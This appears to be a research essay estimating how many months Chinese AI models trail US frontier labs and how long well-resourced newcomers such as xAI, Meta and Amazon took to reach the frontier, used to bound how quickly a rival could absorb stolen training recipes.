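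The most careful calculation of K3's overall lag comes from the pseudonymous analyst scaling01. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and it doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is. scaling01 considers this index a measure of everyday usefulness.

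Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks is similarly skewed, with no hacking tests and little serious mathematics. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

The ECI figure for K3 is imprecise. The score of 155.5 is scaling01's calculation from early results, some of which Moonshot supplied, and its 90% interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's list, the bottom of that range is close to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the top is close to GPT-5.5. So K3 could have been from three to seven months behind.

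yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, has converted Artificial Analysis's index into months for the two earlier models, which allows a comparison of all three.

| Months behind at release | Artificial Analysis index | Broad ability | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2, yaroslavvb | 8, CAISI | 5 to more than 7, UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4, yaroslavvb | 6, CAISI | 4 to 7, UK AISI |
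| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6, scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3, scaling01 | 3 to 5, worked out above |

For every model, the index that emphasises agentic tasks and coding gives the shortest lag. The choice of tests affects the measured lag more than the choice of model does, so the difference between V4 Pro's eight months and K3's one and a half mostly reflects different tests, not a sudden catch-up.

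Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it matched an unnamed American model within 93 days. That would be a lag of three months on the Progress Index, a measure that is only weeks old. K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, trailing the leaders by 11 to 12 points.

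### Why percentages mislead

Some of the most optimistic figures for China are percentages. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, that the performance gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March. Bloomberg's figure was still 9% two months later, so the two must measure different things, and the article doesn't say what Bloomberg's figure is a percentage of.

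A percentage gap between scores depends on where the scale's zero is set. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 on the ECI, only 21% below Fable 5's 160, although more than three years of progress separate the two models. K3 was a few months behind on both benchmarks, but its score is 3% below Fable 5's on the ECI and 58% below the American average on ExploitBench.

To turn a score gap into months, we need to know how fast the leaders have been improving on that test. A gap of 4 points is four months if they gain 12 points a year, but only one month if they gain 48. The lag in months can therefore grow even while the score gap shrinks, as happens when everyone approaches the maximum score and progress slows.

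Even a single index can change over time. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored V4 Pro at 52 and GPT-5.5 at 60. In the autumn, K3.1 Pro scored lower than V4 Pro had, although Moonshot's newer models are clearly better than V4 Pro. The firm had presumably made its index harder. K3.1 Pro was about 20% behind the leaders on the autumn scores, only weeks after Bloomberg's figure of 3%.

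### Looking back and looking forward

All of these lags look backwards. They give the time since the leaders were where the rival is now. scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking lag, which is how long the rival will take to reach the level that the leaders have now. If D is the difference in scores, then

backward lag = D ÷ the leaders' past rate of improvement

forward lag = D ÷ the rival's future rate of improvement.

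The forward and backward lags are equal only if the leader and the rival improve at the same rate. The forward lag can only be forecast until the rival catches up, so people usually quote the backward lag.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161, 5.5 points above K3's. Moonshot's models have been improving by 13.8 points a year, so the company would need almost five months after K3 to match Mythos Preview. K3 came out over three months after the April announcement, so the total lag would be about eight months. scaling01's fuller calculation gives 8.6 months for Moonshot and 11 months for the trend across all Chinese labs, with a 90% interval of 8.7 to 14.4 months. This is about twice K3's backward lag.

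Public release dates can also misstate the gap, because labs have models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, so a forward lag measured from that date is six weeks longer than one measured from the announcement. Chinese labs also finish models before releasing them, so the gap between the labs themselves is wider than the public one only if American labs wait longer. scaling01 suspects that they do, and that their more thorough safety testing could add a month.

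In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese labs up to nine months behind. No one had measured a nine-month lag at that point. The warning still matters for the forward lag because scaling01's forecast assumes that Chinese labs keep improving at their recent pace. According to a related EconoTimes report, limits on computing could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more.

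### What a lag says about stolen code

Stealing a training recipe helps a rival only if the absorption delay is shorter than the time the rival would need to catch up without it, which a forward lag estimates. For a rival that stole the recipe for Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, scaling01's forecast for Chinese labs implies that the delay would have to be less than about 9 to 11 months. The backward lag of four or five months, which most people quote, is the wrong number for this purpose.

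The ceiling is probably too high for a well-resourced rival. Chinese labs have been catching up with much less computing power, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. With more chips, they would presumably have caught up sooner. But benchmarks can also understate the lag, because a rival can match a score without matching the model. V4 Pro had nearly caught up on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but using them to measure the lag would make it six months shorter than CAISI's benchmarks do.

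A rival's benchmark lag doesn't give a minimum for the delay caused by missing skill, because the lag can have other causes. A lab with every necessary skill but too few chips could be eight months behind, and so could a lab with plenty of chips but no engineers who had trained a model at that scale. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the sources of Chinese capability into home-grown ones (domestic compute, talent and data) and those derived from the United States, which include smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and researchers who return home. They want to know whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down, which can't be determined from the present lag because it reflects both kinds of source.

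The same mixture makes it hard to interpret the lag as time spent without the leader's secrets. If some recipes have already leaked, the lag includes any time the recipients spent learning to use them.

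## Separating skill from compute, data and talent

To find how much of a benchmark lag is due to missing skill, an analyst would have to subtract the effect of everything else. Scarce chips, poorer data, less experienced engineers and the length of a training run all add to the lag, while distillation and leaked ideas shorten it. Compute is the easiest factor to start with, because people can at least try to count chips.

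### How large the compute gap is

In the April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. Comparing Anthropic's spending with that of MiniMax and Zhipu suggests the round figure of tenfold, but other ways of counting give anything from 7 to 35 times.

The highest ratios come from company accounts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. That is 23 times the $216 million Zhipu spent and 35 times the $141 million MiniMax spent over 12-month periods beginning later that year. The lowest ratio comes from comparing whole countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Smuggled chips may make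 up a third of China's total.

A lab's total compute is also a poor guide to how much it uses for training. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* points out that Chinese labs have had fewer customers to serve, so more of their chips can go to training. When K3 attracted customers, Moonshot ran short of serving capacity and had to pause new subscriptions (Taboga, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, 2026).

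Estimates for single training runs avoid that problem but involve more guesswork. Epoch AI guesses that DeepSeek's R1 took a tenth as much compute as OpenAI's o1. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates that training K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate assumes that K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token and had as much training data as another company's model. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* puts the number of parameters per token at 65 billion, which would lower the estimate by more than a third.

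### Compute explains too much

When effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it grows tenfold in about ten months. A rival with methods as good as the leader's but a tenth of the compute should therefore trail by about ten months.

CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind. Subtracting the ten months due to compute leaves minus two months for everything else, including missing skill. But missing skill can't make a rival faster, so either something else is shortening the lag or one of the inputs is wrong.

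The result may arise because the inputs describe different companies. The tenfold compute deficit is for MiniMax and Zhipu, while the eight-month lag is for DeepSeek, whose total compute is not public. Comparing countries avoids this mismatch and gives a similar result. China's sevenfold deficit predicts a lag of nearly nine months, while Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months for Chinese models.

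The other handicaps make the puzzle harder, because each should lengthen the lag. Interconnects describes China's data industry as emerging but far behind Anthropic's billion-dollar data budgets. American labs can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, about a twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living.

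Forecasters who reason from compute alone have been too pessimistic about Chinese labs. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis called these labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" only days before Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, released K3. K3 didn't quite reach the frontier, but it came closer than a tenfold compute deficit would predict.

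### Three ways to catch up with less compute

Epoch AI argues that invention, copying and distillation can each narrow the gap only if they help the poorer lab more than the richer one. If both labs become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap stays tenfold.

Invention probably fails this test, because trying out ideas takes compute and some of the best ones, such as the transformer, help more in larger runs. Most of the big innovations, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. A shortage of chips does push a lab towards risky ideas that save compute, and a lab with enormous training runs has more to lose if such an idea fails.

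Cases of copying are more promising for isolating skill. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, the team had built a model with perhaps half the compute that scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, short of AlphaFold 2's 90%. This was closer to rediscovering a method from a strong hint than to learning to use a stolen recipe.

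Ideas also travel in both directions. American developers build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*), and large labs read everyone's papers.

A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. For ordinary improvements, this training time adds less than three months to the lag. If algorithms improve threefold a year, three-month-old methods are about 1.3 times less efficient, which is equivalent to just over one month of growth in effective compute. A breakthrough would add the full three months if it made possible something that the old method could not achieve with any amount of compute.

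If copying worked very well, followers could skip most experiments and put their compute into final training runs. Denain and Wu tested this prediction. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute budget, 12.3% of Zhipu's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. MiniMax seems to fit the prediction, but about 40% of its training cost went on one video model. Without that model, its share falls to about 12%. This is a lower bound, because the total still includes the research that went into the video model. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error margins are wide.

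The same figures suggest that Zhipu, which had few chips, could have spent eight times as much on its final runs if it had stolen a recipe so complete that the company needed no experiments, synthetic data or failed models of its own. A well-resourced rival would gain less, because it could run the experiments anyway.

### How much distillation helps

Epoch AI thinks distillation is the most helpful of the three routes for poorer labs, probably cutting the compute they need several-fold, but the evidence is patchy. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's answers, which cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold on a set of science questions and by orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Because the saving varied so much between the two tests, it may not apply to ability in general.

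Savings are more modest in two broader examples. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they learn from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall.

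Only about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Chinese labs may have collected far more than that from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic traced 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and a negligible 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, discusses these figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably.

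Lambert still doubts that distillation is crucial, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months. A teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse, for reasons that take research to work out, and the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. So distillation itself takes skill, which Chinese labs have had strong reason to develop.

Accusations against particular models haven't settled how much distillation contributed. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence of this and pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). K3 launched only 37 days after Fable 5, which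 left very little time to train on Fable 5's answers. In September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

scaling01 looked for the effect in the pace of progress. Since about August to October 2025, leading Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index, despite having less compute. Distillation could be the cause. So could the fact that following is easier than leading, or that labs tune their models to well-known tests. The comparison also picks out the two Chinese labs that had grown fastest, which would exaggerate any speed-up.

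### Whether imitation can pass on what reinforcement learning teaches

Distillation may be losing its value, because more of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own answers.

Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that copying another model's answers mostly helps a model get started. Reinforcement learning can't begin until the model sometimes succeeds at a task, and a teacher model's examples can get it to that point. The large gains then come from training on the model's own attempts, and using another model's text at that stage does harm. On this view, cutting off access to American models would barely affect reinforcement learning in China.

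In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert similarly disagrees with the analyst Ben Thompson, who wrote that distillation happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. A rival could distill this way by having a stronger model grade its own model's attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert replies that DeepSeek did this on a tiny scale, that graders are unreliable, and that a model like Fable 5 costs too much to use as one.

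DeepSeek's results with R1 suggest that imitation can transfer more than this. R1, which acquired its skill through reinforcement learning, scored 79.8 on the competition mathematics exam. A smaller Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 after being trained only to imitate R1. ByteDance's team had got a Qwen model of the same size to just 50 with reinforcement learning alone.

DeepSeek had a big advantage in that experiment because it could copy R1's full reasoning. American labs now hide their models' reasoning, and Lambert says answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on. The experiment also tested short mathematics problems, which are very different from a software task that takes an agent many hours.

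Labs have since found a better way to transfer these skills, provided they own the teacher model. In *on-policy distillation*, the student model writes an answer and the teacher rates every token, so the student learns from its own attempts and gets far more feedback than a single reward at the end. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* found that this is powerful and can be done at low cost. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek used it for V4, training a separate expert for each subject with reinforcement learning and then distilling them all into a single model.

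The usual form of the method needs the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. Public access to a closed model generally doesn't provide enough of these probabilities, but a thief with the weights could compute them all. The two sides of the dispute are therefore partly describing different situations. Imitation can transfer much of what reinforcement learning teaches if the rival has the teacher or can read its reasoning. A rival that has stolen only code and recipes must do most of the reinforcement learning itself, where any lack of skill would show.

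### How the remainder moves

Borrowing from the leader can be treated as a reduction in the compute deficit. What is left of the lag is then

remainder = observed lag − 12 × log(compute deficit ÷ saving from borrowing) ÷ log(yearly growth).

The table applies this to V4 Pro's eight months. It uses savings of threefold and fivefold for Epoch AI's "several-fold", and the higher growth rate follows from Ho's estimate for algorithms.

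| Compute deficit | Saving from borrowing | Yearly growth | Predicted lag, months | Remainder, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | None | 15× | 10.2 | −2.2 |
| 10× | 3× | 15× | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 10× | 5× | 15× | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 10× | None | 50× | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| 10× | 3× | 50× | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 7× | 3× | 15× | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 35× | 3× | 15× | 10.9 | −2.9 |

Under reasonable assumptions, the remainder ranges from minus three months to plus five. Starting from K3's lag of about five months instead of V4 Pro's eight would reduce every remainder by three months, to at most two.

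A positive remainder would still include the effects of poorer data, the wait for a training run and methods the rival has never seen, so it would not measure the absorption delay. Stealing the recipes would give the rival those methods. Even if the 2.7 months in the table's second row were exactly right, the whole gap could be due to missing secrets, and a thief might then need almost no time to absorb them.

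### Comparisons that could isolate skill

The cleanest test would give the same code, data and chips to two good teams, only one of which had trained the model before. The absorption delay would be the difference between their finishing times. No lab has much reason to pay for such a test, so the evidence has to come from cases that happen to resemble it.

Companies with similar compute are one such case, including rich newcomers such as xAI and Meta. Among established labs, Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If true, that would suggest a very short delay for an experienced team even without the recipe, though Anthropic may already have been working on the idea. Resources alone don't guarantee a good result. In July 2026, Interconnects ranked the best models from Google and Meta below Moonshot's K3, although both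 companies have far more money. Google's entry was one of its smaller Flash models, so the ranking partly reflects when each company released its largest model.

Unlike someone who steals code, people who change employers take their skill with them and leave the code behind. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the investor Alessio Fanelli compares two such moves. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, yet at the time of the interview Fanelli put their Claude models level with GPT-3.5, not GPT-4. Mistral's founders had worked on Meta's Llama, and their model beat Llama models of the same size.

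Fanelli attributes the difference between Anthropic and Mistral to what their people did in their old jobs. But Anthropic was trying to build a much larger and more expensive model than Mistral, so a shortage of compute could explain the difference just as well. To learn about skill from such moves, we would need to know how many chips the new company had and compare its progress with that of an equally equipped company that hired nobody from the leader. The other guest, Shawn Wang, thought that a spy who took GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's emails would still lack the expertise to run huge clusters, and that some of this expertise was specific to the data centre Microsoft had built for OpenAI.

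The third approach compares what labs achieve with the same compute. The coefficients of Mertens and colleagues put OpenAI's efficiency at about 10 times that of small developers, and DeepSeek's at 2.3 times. OpenAI would then be 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, and with equal compute DeepSeek would trail by about seven months at fifteenfold annual growth.

Those seven months would cover secrets, data and skill together, and the estimate is very uncertain. The standard error on OpenAI's coefficient is so large that a 95% interval for its factor runs from about 0.2 to over 500. The compute figures for closed models are uncertain too, because they are outsiders' guesses. The study puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. At the chip prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese labs, the $200 million that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI spent on pretraining would buy roughly 10²⁶,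 a fortieth as much. If the lower figure is closer, the study overstates how much of GPT-4.5's performance came from compute rather than OpenAI's methods. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these guesses, and compute remained the main driver of progress at the frontier. But this excludes most of the leading closed models, which are the ones a thief would want to copy.

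## How long rich newcomers took to reach the frontier

Several rich Western companies have tried to catch up with the leading labs while lacking little except the leaders' code. They could buy chips freely, so their delays are easier to interpret than those of Chinese models, which trail by an average of seven months according to Epoch AI. The Western companies could also hire people from the leading labs, which a thief might not be able to do.

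### xAI made up for inefficiency with chips

Elon Musk founded xAI on 9 March 2023, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of xAI*. LabIndex's *xAI* lists 11 researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft Research as co-founders. The company therefore had experienced staff from the start, but it took much longer to get a large cluster. Fortune (2024) reported that Colossus, its data centre in Tennessee, started up in early September 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that Musk said the whole project had taken 122 days.

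By LabIndex's account, xAI then trained Grok 3 on 200,000 chips, with ten times the compute used for its predecessor, and released it in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 87% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, which came out about two weeks after Colossus started up, scored 60%. On the ECI, Grok 4 was about one month behind the trend of the leading models. xAI reached that level 28 months after its founding and ten months after Colossus started up.

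xAI reached the frontier partly by using more compute than it should have needed. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and by Ho's comparison GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute and performed about as well. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a factor of five equals about seven months of growth (12 × log 5 ÷ log 15), so xAI would have been roughly that much further behind with only as much compute as OpenAI used. This gap reflects secrets and data as well as skill, and the factor of five is an outsider's estimate. But it suggests that a rival with enough spare chips can make up for a good deal of missing skill, at least for one or two models.

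xAI didn't keep its position. LabIndex gives Grok 4.20, a 2026 model, a score of 48 on Artificial Analysis's main index, at a time when the leaders scored 57. FutureSearch, in a forecast of which lab would lead at the end of 2026, had already called Grok 4 and its successor "underwhelming".

### Meta before and after the hiring drive

Meta had been close to the frontier before it fell behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts how many days after a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index a company published the weights of a model with the same score. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, was 71 days behind.

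Nine months later Meta released Llama 4. Its two models, Maverick and Scout, scored 18 and 13 on the main index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), critics accused Meta of manipulating its test results, and a Meta executive denied that the company had trained on test sets.

It is hard to blame this on a lack of practical skill, since Meta had recently trained a model nearly as good as the best. Some of the people who trained it may have left, but more probably the frontier had moved. OpenAI and DeepSeek had both released reasoning models, and Maverick and Scout were not reasoning models.

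In mid-2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta spent billions of dollars to staff and equip the unit. Techpoint Africa reports that the rebuilding took nine months and cost $14.3 billion. The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 and scored 52, five points below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

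DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched that score of 52 later in April. yaroslavvb's figures put V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the frontier, so Muse Spark was at most about two months behind on this index. The true gap could have been much wider, because CAISI's tests put V4 Pro eight months behind. Muse Spark's results on agentic tasks were mediocre. Artificial Analysis rated it at 1427 on a test of real-world work tasks, well below GPT-5.4's 1676 but above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1320.

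The new staff can't be credited with all of Muse Spark's improvement, because Meta changed its managers, its methods and the type of model at the same time as its researchers. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Meta calling the model "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts". According to VentureBeat, Meta also reports that Muse Spark reaches its level of reasoning with less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick. Ho thinks the whole field improves about tenfold a year, so a competent team that started again with current methods might have done as well.

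Meta has since stayed near the front without leading. In July, an updated Muse Spark trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding benchmark. In October, a newer Meta model, Muse Wonder Full, ranked first on one of the nine tests in the revised main index, but Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places overall and Google the sixth (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### Amazon's long delay and quick finish

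Amazon has had a team working towards AGI since 2023, first under Rohit Prasad, previously head scientist for its voice assistant Alexa, according to Fortune's *Amazon shakes up its AI leadership* (2025). Its first Nova models appeared in December 2024, after nearly two years of speculation (Goldman, *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan*, 2024). Nova Premier, released in April 2025, scored 19 on the Artificial Analysis index, about the same as Llama 4 Maverick, according to LabIndex's *Amazon*.

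Lack of money didn't hold Amazon back. LabIndex says the company has deployed over 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, though it rents computing to others, so its model builders would have had only some of them. Amazon also hired experienced teams. GeekWire reports that it brought in several dozen people from the startup Adept, who became the core of its AGI Lab in San Francisco, and hired the team of the robotics startup Covariant, including co-founder Pieter Abbeel.

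In December 2025 Prasad's departure was announced, and Amazon combined its work on models and chips under Peter DeSantis. Abbeel took over the team that builds the base model, according to Amazon. Six months later DeSantis admitted that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work, according to eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing*. In July 2026 Amazon closed the AGI Lab and cut jobs. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* described this as the clearest sign yet that Amazon had stepped back from the race.

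Less than five months later, Amazon released Ergo. Raschka calculates that it was 175 days behind the frontier, level with Claude Fable 5. Moonshot, a far smaller company, was only 64 days behind when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. In *Podcast #21*, Nathan Lambert (2026) describes Ergo as having a fairly standard architecture and about a trillion parameters. If so, Amazon didn't need a new design to match Claude Fable 5, but the description leaves out Ergo's data and post-training, which may be where the secrets are.

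Amazon's (2026) published scores for Ergo show uneven progress. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Ergo solved 74% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved 75%. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Ergo solved 21% and Fable 5.2 solved 73%. Ergo also beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests but lost to it on eight of the nine public ones. Moonshot may have tuned its model to the public tests, or Amazon's engineers may have prepared Ergo for the kind of work Amazon does, even though they kept the test tasks out of training.

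### Google had the staff and the chips already

Google was not a newcomer when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, since it had invented the transformer and had its own chips and experienced researchers. It still took about 18 months to reach the ECI's trend line and 28 months to take the lead. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models has Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 at the end of March 2025, two points above OpenAI's o1, though the error margins overlap. OpenAI's o3 overtook it 16 days later.

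A shortage of general skill or compute can't explain much of that delay. Google may have lacked some of OpenAI's unpublished methods, but it may also have been slow to decide that a chatbot was worth building. An outsider who knew only that the delay lasted 28 months could easily have mistaken hesitation for a lack of know-how.

| Company | Start | Resources | First competitive model | Time taken | Distance at release | Later position |
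|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Founding, March 2023 | 200,000 chips by early 2025; 11 co-founders from established labs | Grok 4, July 2025 | 28 months | About 1 month (ECI) | 48 to the leaders' 57, spring 2026 |
| Meta | New unit, mid-2025 | $115–135 billion capital budget for 2026; large hiring drive | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months | Up to about 2 months (main index) | No higher than 50 to the leader's 58, October 2026 |
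| Amazon | AGI team, 2023 | Over 500,000 of its own chips, shared with customers; teams from Adept and Covariant | Ergo, December 2026 | 3 to 4 years | 175 days (Progress Index) | 177 days, two days later |
| Google | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Own chips and existing staff | Gemini, May 2024; in the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 18 months; 28 to lead | None (ECI) | 50 to the leader's 58, October 2026 |

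The distances come from different indexes, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Meta's distance would probably be larger on harder tests. The times depend even more on the starting date. Amazon took three to four years counting from the creation of its AGI team, but one year counting from Abbeel's appointment. Meta's time would be more than three years instead of nine months if it were counted from ChatGPT's release, as Google's is.

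### What money buys

Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. These cases are consistent with that, but they also show that compute isn't enough. Amazon and Meta both had a great deal of compute in April 2025, when their models scored 19 and 18.

Hiring is another plausible explanation, because a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta brings a sense of which loss spikes to ignore and which experimental results to trust. Meta's nine months therefore show that a company can buy enough tacit skill, and put it to use, in less than a year, not that the skill is unimportant. If skill could only grow slowly inside one organisation, Muse Spark should have been much worse.

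Hiring an experienced team doesn't always work. Amazon built its AGI Lab around Adept's staff. The lab grew to about 80 people but closed after about 18 months, and its head, David Luan, had left by then. We can't tell whether the team lacked skill, Amazon gave it the wrong job, or managers lost patience. Amazon had also invested $8 billion in Anthropic, so it had a stake in a leading lab whether or not its own models succeeded.

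Other companies with good access to chips may not be trying very hard to lead. Nvidia makes the chips that everyone else is waiting to buy, but its Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 4% of the tasks on Amazon's private software engineering test, compared with 65% for Ergo. Lambert thinks Nvidia wants to make open models a cheap commodity, presumably so that more people buy its hardware, and it can do that without having the best model.

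Catch-up times collected from public releases will also include too many fast ones, because nobody can benchmark a model that a company abandons, and companies seldom explain what went wrong. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model. Business Insider reported in July that Amazon was phasing out several of its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs*. The same report said Amazon's engineers were to focus on a new strategy that included competing at the frontier, so Amazon was not only retreating.

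### An upper bound on the absorption delay

A thief can always ignore the stolen code, so the absorption delay is at most the time a similar company needed without it. That time should be measured from the day the company has suitable staff and chips until it reaches the level the leader had on that day.

By this measure, Meta took at most nine months to reach the leader's starting level, from the creation of its new unit to Muse Spark. xAI took at most ten months, from the start of Colossus to Grok 4, and Amazon took at most 12, from Abbeel's appointment to Ergo. These limits are loose because each company was well past that level by the end of the period. Ergo, for example, matched a model that Anthropic released six months after Abbeel took over.

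If each company spent three of those months on a training run that even a skilled team would have needed, a lack of skill delayed Meta by at most six months, xAI by at most seven and Amazon by at most nine.

These companies also had to choose an architecture and a data mixture, write or adapt the training code, build tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, and find out which ideas failed. A thief could skip most of this work, because on the first day it would have the leader's answers and any logs the leader kept. Nobody outside Meta knows how much of its six months went to this work, but if it was half, only three months were left for learning things that the stolen files wouldn't contain.

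Meta and xAI had staff who had worked at leading labs, while the well-resourced rival that steals the code has none. The limits on delay drawn from Meta and xAI could therefore be too low for this rival, since a team without that experience might need longer even with the code. Amazon is a better match. The teams it is known to have bought came from an AI startup and a robotics company, and it had already trained several generations of large but not very good models. Nine months is therefore the safer limit on the delay that missing skill adds, or 12 months including the training run.

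The limit applies to a rival as well run as Amazon was in its best year. Amazon made little progress towards the frontier between its first Nova models and December 2025, despite having money, chips and experienced people. A rival with similar managers that stole the leader's code might have wasted it too, but more training skill would not have fixed the management problem.

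## How much written recipes and AI agents replace experience

Meta, xAI and Amazon had to devise most of their own recipes. Researchers who reproduce a published system start with part of another team's recipe, so their situation is closer to that of someone who stole one. How long they need depends heavily on what the original team left out.

### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3

The academics who came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months knew little about how it worked. According to Epoch AI, they knew that DeepMind's system predicted a structure directly from a set of related protein sequences, that it used attention (the central mechanism of the transformer), and that its last stage handled rotations consistently. They didn't know the detailed architecture, the loss functions or the training methods. DeepMind published all of that on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics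 published their own system. Their system took four weeks to train on 64 chips, so they probably spent most of the seven months on design and experiments. Somebody with DeepMind's code could have skipped most of that work.

Other teams tried to rebuild AlphaFold 2 from the full paper. DeepMind had also released the finished weights and the code for running the model, but not the training code or data. The OpenFold team, led from Columbia University, wrote its own training code, rebuilt the data and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy after about a year. It had far more information than the first team but took longer, probably because it aimed for a full match and nobody was waiting for one. Anyone who needed a protein structure could already use DeepMind's weights.

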